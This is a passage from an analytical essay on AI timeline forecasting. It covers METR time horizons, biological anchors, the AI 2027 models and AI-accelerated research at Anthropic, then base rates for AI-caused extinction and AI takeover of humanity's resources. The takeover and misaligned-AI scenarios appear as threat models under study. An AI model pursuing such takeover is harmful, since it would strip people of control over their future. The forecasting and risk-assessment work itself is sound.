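| Since 2019 | 196 days | 25 months | 48 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | 32 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | 21 months |

Counting from February 2026, the month-long horizon arrives in early 2028, mid-2027 or January 2027. All three dates come from the same measurements.

The longest window has the most data, but the extra data helps only if one process produced all of it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase this kind of training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. The post argues that once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power, and progress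 will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. If that's right, neither the fast trend nor the slow one will hold for the whole forecast period. Several causal models of AI progress take the time horizon as an input and include similar assumptions.

Shorter windows also contain fewer models. In February 2026, akimakimov wrote in *AGI Progress Journal* that the doubling time was 45.5 days, calculated from only the previous six months. At that rate, a month-long horizon would have been less than six months away. But six months is too short for measurements this noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is clearly better and was released more than a year later.

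### How good the measurements are

METR's 95 percent range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the month-long horizon 13 to 20 months away. The starting point is also uncertain, since the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes with a range of 170 to 729. The top of that range is 2.1 doublings above the bottom, or about nine months of progress at the 131-day rate.

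The choice of tasks matters about as much. In January 2026 METR removed some flawed tasks and expanded its collection from 170 to 228. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Changes like these shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The shorter doubling time alone moves the projected date of a month-long horizon about four months earlier.

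The longest tasks are the hardest to measure reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most in 2025 and contained only 14 tasks. The topics of those 14 tasks were public, so a developer could train models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to, and raise the measured horizon.

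METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a correction to a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier ones less, which flattens the trend slightly. By itself, a 20 percent cut to the starting horizon delays the forecast by about a third of a doubling, or between one and two months for the three windows. A chart by Dror Poleg with data up to April 2026 gives METR's doubling times as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so the correction and the newer models have left the forecast nearly unchanged.

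A harder problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the enlarged task collection "nearly saturated", and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Of the 3.8 doublings between 12 and 167 hours, 3.4 lie above that limit. Until METR has longer tasks, nobody can use this series to check whether the trend has continued, sped up or stalled.

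*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that even the existing data fit more than one curve. A steady exponential is the simplest choice, but people who expect AI to speed up its own development have reason to choose a steeper curve.

### A second measure of AI progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. A later Epoch AI analysis gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

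The index therefore supports treating 2024 as the start of a faster period, and it shows no clear further acceleration since. On both measures, using only the recent data roughly halves the forecast time to reach any given level. Their agreement makes it more likely that the speed-up was real, since errors in METR's tasks can't explain a similar change in the index. It is weaker evidence that the faster pace will continue, because both measures track the same companies' models and a single cause could slow both.

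The index is harder to turn into a date for transformative AI because a score of 200, unlike a month of work, has no obvious meaning outside the scale.

### How often trends break

Forecasters can also treat a trend as one of a reference class of technological trends and ask how often such trends break. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, investigated nearly forty trends in a study it updated in 2020. It measured each sudden jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, such as the first nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful for their weight than any earlier explosive.

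About a third of the trends had at least one jump that large. Over the years covered, each trend averaged roughly one such jump per thousand years, or about a 1 percent chance per decade. The researchers had picked many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so the rate for ordinary trends is probably lower.

This is a true outside view and a reason to doubt any forecast that relies on a sudden leap in AI. But the study counted leaps ahead of a trend, so it offers little guidance on how often trends stall or change slope, and the difference between METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days is a change of slope. The averages also include centuries when technology moved slowly, so they may be a poor match for a field where the leading measure doubles several times in two years.

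### Do these measures track what matters?

World output is close to what people mean by a transformation of society, but nearly all of the data on it predates AI. Time horizons and benchmark scores measure AI directly, though people disagree about how well they predict its effects.

The case for time horizons is that they use a unit people understand. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calls them the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The tasks used to measure time horizons also resemble the work of AI developers, so longer horizons could be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research.

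METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, explains that a time horizon measures the human labor a task would otherwise require, not how long an AI system can work independently. A model may finish a ten-hour task in minutes or fail one that takes a person half an hour. A month-long horizon at 50 percent also means failing half the time on month-long tasks. That is tolerable when someone can easily check the result and start again, but much less so when a mistake does serious harm or is hard to notice.

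*How to game the METR plot* suggests that a model's time horizon may add little information beyond the share of tasks it gets right. If so, the horizon is a benchmark score expressed in hours, and a forecast of "month-long" AI is a forecast of performance on METR's kind of task. A model can also improve on one test but not on another. akimakimov describes one that made massive gains on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, while its time horizon was 390 minutes, slightly below its predecessor's 394. METR says it is studying how success on benchmarks translates into real-world impact.

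Hanson's account of growth modes suggests tracking a different series, one for an activity that is still small but growing fast. He expected each new mode to grow at its own fast rate long before it affected the whole economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Christiano described AI similarly. If the automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later.

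A sector that started at 0.1 percent of the economy and doubled its share every year would need almost seven years to reach 10 percent. That share would measure economic impact much more directly than task length does, but forecasters would have to agree on which work counts as automated before extrapolating it. If a worker uses AI for half of a task, the work could count as fully automated, half automated or not automated at all.

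## Causal models of AI progress

To predict the date of transformative AI from a time horizon or an index score, a forecaster has to decide how high it must go. In a causal model, the forecaster gives a reason for that threshold and estimates how quickly developers will reach it. Two models have dominated the discussion. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model based its threshold on the computation nature used to produce human intelligence. The AI Futures Project's model, first published in 2025, forecasts when AI will take over the work of building AI.

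### Biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, then a senior researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated the computation needed to train a transformative system, projected how much developers could afford each year, and looked for the year when they could afford enough.

GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how many more a transformative system would need, so Cotra used several quantities from biology, or "anchors", as guesses:

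- **A human lifetime.** If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person who has lived a billion (10⁹) seconds, or about 32 years, has used 10²⁴ operations.
- **Evolution.** This anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems over the whole history that led to the human brain.
- **The size of the brain or the genome.** An AI model stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters. These anchors assume that it needs about as many as the brain or the genome has, then estimate the cost of training a model that big.

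For brain-sized models, the cost depends heavily on how long the model must act before it finds out how well it did. In simplified form:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

A year has about 32 million seconds, so a model that learns from year-long examples needs 32 million times as much computation as one that learns from the same number of one-second examples.

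Epoch AI gives the full range of requirements as 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. According to its *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90 percent of her weight across the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

To project what developers could afford, she multiplied three quantities:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

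The word "effective" is there because an algorithm that needs half as many operations is worth as much as twice the hardware.

Cotra's model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052. In the near term, this is close to Davidson's estimate from the record of past failure. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, reads Cotra's model as giving more than 10 percent by 2036, compared with Davidson's 8 percent. By 2100, the estimates are about 80 percent and 20 percent. Epoch AI found the same pattern in other models. The outside views it reviewed give much more probability to dates centuries away than the causal models do. That extra probability most likely covers futures where AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

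In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward by twelve years, to 2040. She was still using the same model, but much of the shift came from her lowering the threshold for what counts as transformative and becoming more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough.

### One bad growth rate

By 2026, many forecasters thought even 2040 was late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines where the model went wrong, relying on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared its assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the measured rate was about 200 percent. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

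Cotra based her estimate of 30 percent a year mainly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She used a lower figure because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative system. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was by then an easy one.

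A rough calculation shows how much this one input matters. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations, twelve powers of ten more than GPT-3.

| Yearly gain in algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's estimate) | 3.6× | 22 |
| 1.7× (the image study, unadjusted) | 4.7× | 18 |
| 3× (measured) | 8.3× | 13 |
| 3×, with measured growth in computing power too | 10.7× | 12 |

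Cotra's own median was later than the top row implies because she also assumed that spending growth would have to slow. Correcting only her rate of algorithmic progress still takes nine years off the forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Most of the error therefore came from the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had "done very little research into", although critics focused mostly on the anchors.

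She had been open about this and gave readers tools for changing the inputs. But her published distribution gave less than a 10 percent probability to transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had pointed out that the distribution was too narrow because the model used single fixed values, instead of ranges, for inputs such as algorithmic progress. Someone who doesn't know whether algorithms improve by 30 or 200 percent a year shouldn't be 90 percent sure of a forecast that depends on that rate.

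Crox also put the measured rates into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which lets AI speed up its own development. The median moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favor, since 2030 matches current opinion. This support is weaker than it sounds, because current opinion is itself a forecast, and many of the people who hold it learned to think about the question from Cotra's report. The amount of computing power required still can't be checked against data, though its growth can.

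### Do the anchors constrain anything?

Yudkowsky thought it was unsound to forecast AI from the amount of computation that evolution or a brain uses, because that amount depends on how evolution and brains work, and engineers will build AI in some other way. Someone in 1900 could not have used the energy a goose burns on its migration to predict when aircraft would cross the Atlantic. He also expected a change in AI methods too large to count as a steady gain in efficiency. A modest amount of computing might be enough after the right discovery, even if no affordable amount would have been enough before it.

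Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, replied that the anchors are better at setting limits than at picking a date. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that developers will probably reach some of the report's more extreme milestones this century, and that reaching them would strongly suggest transformative AI is feasible. If developers have enough computation to repeat something like evolution's entire search, they don't need to know how to do better than evolution. I find this the most defensible use of the anchors, although it assumes that engineers lack only the computation that evolution had, when evolution also had a whole planet as its environment.

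The other reply is that events have so far favored Cotra's picture. Astral Codex Ten finds only one major change in the pattern of progress since her report: around 2024, developers began having models do more computation while answering. It does not count this as the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. Progress has mostly come from more computing power and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra's model assumed.

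Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than his reason for it. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would look for others and probably find one that worked sooner. AI would therefore arrive before 2050, either because existing methods succeeded sooner than expected or because new ones replaced them. Existing methods now seem to be succeeding sooner than expected. His argument doesn't depend on knowing which route will work, while Cotra's model made estimates for only one.

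### A model of AI doing AI research

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes in detail how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence within about three years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. He also says the group accepted that a detailed story was less likely to come true than a vague one.

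The forecasts behind the scenario use milestones defined by what an AI company would do:

- An **automated coder** is an AI that a company would rather keep for programming than keep all its human software engineers.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

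The milestone in the original 2025 model was a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding version of the automated coder. One of the model's methods estimated the date by extending METR's time horizon to the length thought necessary for that milestone. The group's later model covers the automation of coding and then of "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. In this model, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

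In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long criticism of the original model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, says that much of the criticism concerned the model's "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. One argument for such a curve is that an AI that could do everything people can would have an unlimited time horizon, and an ordinary exponential never becomes infinite. But the choice of curve can affect the forecast more than the data do.

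Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months. If each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months.

| Required horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 30 months | 22 months |
| 20,000 hours | 43 months | 27 months |
| 2 million hours | 69 months | 34 months |
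| No finite limit | never | 40 months |

With the accelerating curve, making the requirement a thousand times harder delays the forecast by only a year. The result therefore depends heavily on the 10 percent and only slightly on what a coder needs to be able to do.

titotal wanted a model to have either strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to existing data before people based decisions on it, and thought this one had neither. Lifland released an updated version before the criticism appeared. It dealt with some of the objections, but titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, maintained that most of them still stood. Lifland answered that the model was imperfect but still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let other people find its faults. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defends the group on a different point, arguing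 that titotal in places demanded too close a match between curves and past data.

Being the least bad model justifies studying it, but not trusting its dates. Lifland seems to have agreed, since he set his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

### Which inputs moved the dates

The AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

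Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. With newer METR data, both shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months, to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

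The measurements support the faster doubling rate, which would shorten Kokotajlo's wait from 55 months to 40 if ten doublings remained. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months, but the only new evidence for that change was his impression of a model.

By August the group had lost confidence in the horizon as a threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement about the superexponential curve leads to "vastly different predictions". That concedes much of titotal's complaint. Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. If the uplift is U today, U\* is the level at which coding is automated, and U − 1 doubles every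 d months, then:

months remaining = d × log₂[(U\* − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20 for the automated coder. That gives 5 × log₂(19/1), or 21 months, which lands in May 2028. Other values the group discussed give quite different dates:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | May 2028 |
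| 1.2× | 5 months | 20× | May 2029 |
| 1.04× | 5 months | 20× | April 2030 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | September 2027 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | November 2027 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | September 2028 |

The uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 comes from a METR study, which METR believed was biased low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The uplift of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may well overestimate it. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgment between them. The growth rate is even less reliable, because the group compared the survey with an earlier one whose figure of 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later figure was a geometric mean.

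The group also tried extending AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat encouraging, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the same few people guessed all the inputs, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed what they already thought. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for the full one. Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's.

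### November 2026

The next revision was much larger. After studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR estimated in early November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

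Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. In August, his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had been around the end of 2028. Now everyone in the group expected one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

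The faulty input was the same one that had moved the dates in December 2025, when the group decided that its original model expected too much help from AI too early. By the group's own reading of METR's report, that help was now five months ahead of the original scenario.

They used several methods for the new dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
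| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the main model that match METR's 1.7× | February 2027 |

The February date is the least convincing. If a model's structure is sound, a forecaster can learn about its inputs by running it thousands of times with different values and keeping only the runs that match a new observation. But fewer than 4 percent of the runs matched, so either something unlikely happened or the structure is wrong, and the group could not confidently tell which. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May pushed the date later.

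The simple extrapolations don't have this problem, but they rely on data from one company, much of it from the same few months. Some people who also expect rapid progress were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent and worried that others were overreacting.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

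A 1.7x speed-up is a big change even if it never grows. Work that would have taken five years at the old pace takes just under three. The much earlier dates for superintelligence depend on the separate claim that the speed-up will continue to rise.

Davidson's research equation, with L for research effort, A for the level of technology and φ for the effect of past discoveries on later ones, shows what it requires. Dividing progress by A gives the growth rate:

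growth rate = δ × L × A^(φ − 1)

Suppose that better AI adds to research effort, so that L rises in proportion to Aˢ. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(s + φ − 1), and growth accelerates by itself only if s + φ is greater than 1. If φ is 0, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed amount of effort can produce, so effort has to more than double for growth to accelerate. With s at 1.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 41 percent. With s at 0.5, each doubling lowers it by 29 percent, even though research effort still rises.

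METR's report is good evidence that AI is contributing to the acceleration in AI progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The acceleration also surprised people who follow AI progress closely. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

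It is much weaker evidence about s and φ. Estimating those would require watching the speed-up change as the models improve, over a longer period than one year at one company. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the following twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and did not trust the conclusion. Infobae also reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

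Outsiders can do little to settle this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. Employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight. Even if employees did work 12 times as fast, the company wouldn't move 12 times as fast if they spent the time saved waiting for experiments to finish.

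### Trends and base rates inside the models

Most of the inputs to these two causal models are extrapolations, though people often present causal models as the alternative to extrapolation. Cotra extended past trends in computing prices and algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project extends trends in time horizons, revenue and employee surveys. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but in August the group assumed it would grow five to seven times a year because it expected growth to slow soon. The causal part of each model determines how the trends combine and when one of them should depart from its past course.

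Causal models also contain base rates, though these can be hard to recognize. METR's figure for coding uplift is an average over a set of past programming tasks. When Lifland moved his August forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, he corrected the model by how far wrong its predecessor seemed to have been. This is the method Flyvbjerg uses for bridges, but with only one past case in the reference class. Three months later, the model turned out to be wrong in the opposite direction.

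Forecasts based on reference classes also rely on causal assumptions. Epoch AI reviewed one such forecast, built on Hanson's growth modes. To turn the date of the next growth mode into a date for transformative AI, a forecaster must also estimate how likely AI is to cause the change, and the history of farming doesn't help with that estimate.

### What gets left out

A causal model includes only the obstacles its author thought of. In August Lifland pointed out that his group's model assumes the supply of training data will improve as fast as algorithms do. If it improves more slowly, the model's dates are too early. His co-author Brendan Halstead worried that AI might become very capable at narrow technical work but remain too unreliable in its judgment, or too poorly aligned with what its users want, for a company to hand over its programming. The model also left out a deliberate slowdown.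 The group hadn't decided until August whether its forecasts allowed for one. It now says they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using them to predict when these systems will exist has to account for a possible slowdown separately.

Leaving out routes to transformative AI has the opposite effect. If two independent approaches each have a 30 percent chance of producing it by some year, the chance that at least one does is 51 percent, so a forecaster who models only one will be much too low. Epoch AI describes a model of whole brain emulation, or scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. The model's median date for scanning, neuroscience, computing power and funding all being ready is 2064. Transformative AI doesn't need brain emulation, so that date is at best a limit on how late it could arrive if every other route fails. The model also treats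 these requirements as independent, though better scans would surely speed up neuroscience.

Forecasters can't tell from a causal model's known weaknesses which way to correct it. Cotra's model left out AI's help with research, and its forecast now looks too late. The *AI 2027* scenario included that help and predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, that progress has been about 75 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of the error can sensibly widen the range. In August the model gave Halstead a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by 2035. He thought that was too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 percent, which were also guesses.

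## Base rates for an AI catastrophe

Whether superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe is a separate question from when it will arrive. There have been no superhuman AIs so far, so a base rate for catastrophe has to come from other kinds of event. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, collects six sets of such events and works out what each implies. It won a prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and he knew of no earlier attempt.

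### Six classes and two outcomes

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. Neither is quite the same as an existential catastrophe, because extinction leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and AI control includes futures in which people are better off.

His main figures cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. He presents them as priors for extinction by 2070, but this is strictly correct only if the AI had arrived almost immediately. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI will ever arrive should halve the figures.

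Within each class, he started with equal weights, reduced the weight of near-duplicates, and made some intuitive adjustments. Across classes, he gave the most weight to new species, followed by known extinction threats. He then summarized the estimates with an ordinary average and a geometric mean. The geometric mean multiplies the numbers together and takes a root, so small values influence it much more than they influence the ordinary average.

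| Reference class | Extinction: range | Extinction: average | Extinction: geometric mean | AI control: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% | – |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Product defects | near 0 to 59% | 2.3% | 0.06% | – |
| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% | 31% |
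| Governments and companies | – | – | – | 20% |
| **All classes** | – | **3.8%** | **0.03%** | **16%** |

### New species and old ones

People who worry about AI often compare it to the rise of humans, which left gorillas dependent on human choices for their survival. Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the comparison. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) and 67 percent of megafauna genera (groups of related species) died out shortly after humans arrived.

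Humans may be an unusual newcomer, though. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven living species of great ape have never driven anything extinct. Averaging over all eight species lowers the 50 percent to 6 percent, and averaging over about 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1 percent.

This choice affects the answer more than any of the data on extinctions. Averaging has the advantage that it doesn't rely on a single species, which shows little about what usually happens when a capable newcomer appears, but gorillas may not belong in the class. Freitas-Groff cites AI risk researcher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Carlsmith meant this as a warning against assuming that intelligence brings power, but it also suggests that a species may become dangerous only above some level of ability, which humans alone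 have reached. Freitas-Groff accepts that the exceptional species is probably also the most intelligent one, so AI could pose an even larger threat than humans pose to other animals.

Other definitions of the reference class give lower figures than the megafauna do. About 16 percent of mammal species could be extinct within a century. When people brought a new predatory mammal to an island, the chance that a given bird species there died out rose by about 0.6 percentage points. New plant-eating mammals had no such effect.

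Humans also did far more damage where they arrived suddenly. They seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 percent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where they had lived much longer. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with worries about a fast AI takeoff.

In the comments on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested the other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens* as a closer reference class. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and found about 18 species, of which perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of modern humans, a rate of about 6 percent. He thought the evidence was too unclear to include, since climate change may have caused most of these extinctions and some species partly merged with ours. The evidence still led him to give the species class more weight.

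The causes of these extinctions, such as hunting and disease, may have little to do with AI. Freitas-Groff replies that in each case a species used its surroundings without regard for its neighbors, which is also what people fear from AI. The cases do look alike when described that generally, but Yudkowsky's similarity test requires similar forces, and hunting by humans is a very different process from whatever an AI would do.

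Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so using this class also requires converting their timescale to one for AI. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would move no faster than a species does, which rules out extinctions like those of the megafauna within fifty years. He gave the other half to measuring time in computation, using estimates from Cotra's model of AI timelines, so his most important base rate depends partly on a causal model.

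### Inventions that might have killed everyone

Past technologies are a more obvious comparison. From a list of historic inventions, Freitas-Groff picked those he could imagine causing something like extinction. None of them did, so he had the same problem as Davidson, who had to estimate the probability of AGI from a record of only failures.

He used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a curve over the possible values of the risk. It has the same effect as adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary safe invention to the record. If k of n threatening inventions had caused extinction, the estimate for the next one would be:

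(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With no extinctions, k is zero and the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). The estimate then depends on n, the number of inventions that count as threatening, which Freitas-Groff counted in three ways. This table gives approximate values of n, calculated backward from his results.

| What he counted | n | Estimated risk | Highest risk consistent with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies he would probably have found threatening, judging by the share of today's emerging ones that seem so | 7 | 6.3% | 49% |
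| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Individual threatening inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The last column uses a looser standard. It gives the risk per invention, 1 − 0.01^(1/n), at which there would have been only a 1 percent chance of no catastrophe in n inventions.

Counting individual inventions instead of categories cuts the estimate to about an eighth, even though the historical record is the same. If three kinds of explosive work in much the same way, it isn't clear whether they count as three tests of human survival or one.

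The count matters this much only because the formula starts with such a high prior, a 50 percent chance that the first threatening invention kills everybody. This is Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and half a virtual success, and Davidson rejected a starting point of 1/2 for AGI. If a forecaster instead starts at 1 in 300 with one virtual success, as Davidson did, the estimate is 0.33 percent after seven safe inventions and 0.26 percent after 81, so it depends far more on the starting point than on the count.

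Freitas-Groff expects the invention estimates to be too high, partly because they leave out how long humanity has already survived. He suggests treating them as something like an upper bound.

### Asteroids, recalled cars and AI accidents

The class of known extinction threats gives by far the lowest estimates. It includes asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The highest estimate is a yearly chance of about 1 in 90,000 that bioterrorism kills everyone. It is extrapolated from the pattern of smaller attacks.

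Freitas-Groff gives two reasons for using this class: the case for AI risk rests mostly on arguments, as the case for other threats once did, and killing everyone is hard whatever the method. But he thinks the figures are probably too low for AI, since an AI, unlike an asteroid, could pursue human extinction deliberately.

The data on product defects are better, but their link to extinction is unclear. Manufacturers recalled 59 percent of car models within fifty years of production, and 8 percent for a fault that could kill. Regulators or manufacturers withdrew 1.4 percent of new drugs for safety reasons. The lowest rate is the chance that a given person dies from a defect in recalled meat, about 2 in 10 billion. These rates measure how often products go badly wrong, but the data don't show which severity of failure corresponds to an AI that kills everyone.

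For existing AI systems, Freitas-Groff used a database of AI incidents. He fitted curves to the number of people killed in each incident and extended them to 8 billion deaths. There were at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. A bell curve gave a yearly chance of zero for that many deaths, while a Pareto curve, which allows for occasional huge disasters, gave up to 1 in 10,000. Two of the averages he published for this class lie outside the ranges beside them, so some of the figures must be wrong. He considered the class uninformative about extinction anyway.

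### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable ways of combining the reference classes give a prior of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. He doesn't derive these endpoints, but his other figures show why the range is so wide.

Relying only on the known threats gives an estimate of about 1 in 19,000, below the bottom of his range. Relying on the megafauna and treating humans as one of four genera of great ape gives 17 percent, very close to the top. If humans are not averaged with other apes, the estimate rises to 50 or 67 percent, well above the range.

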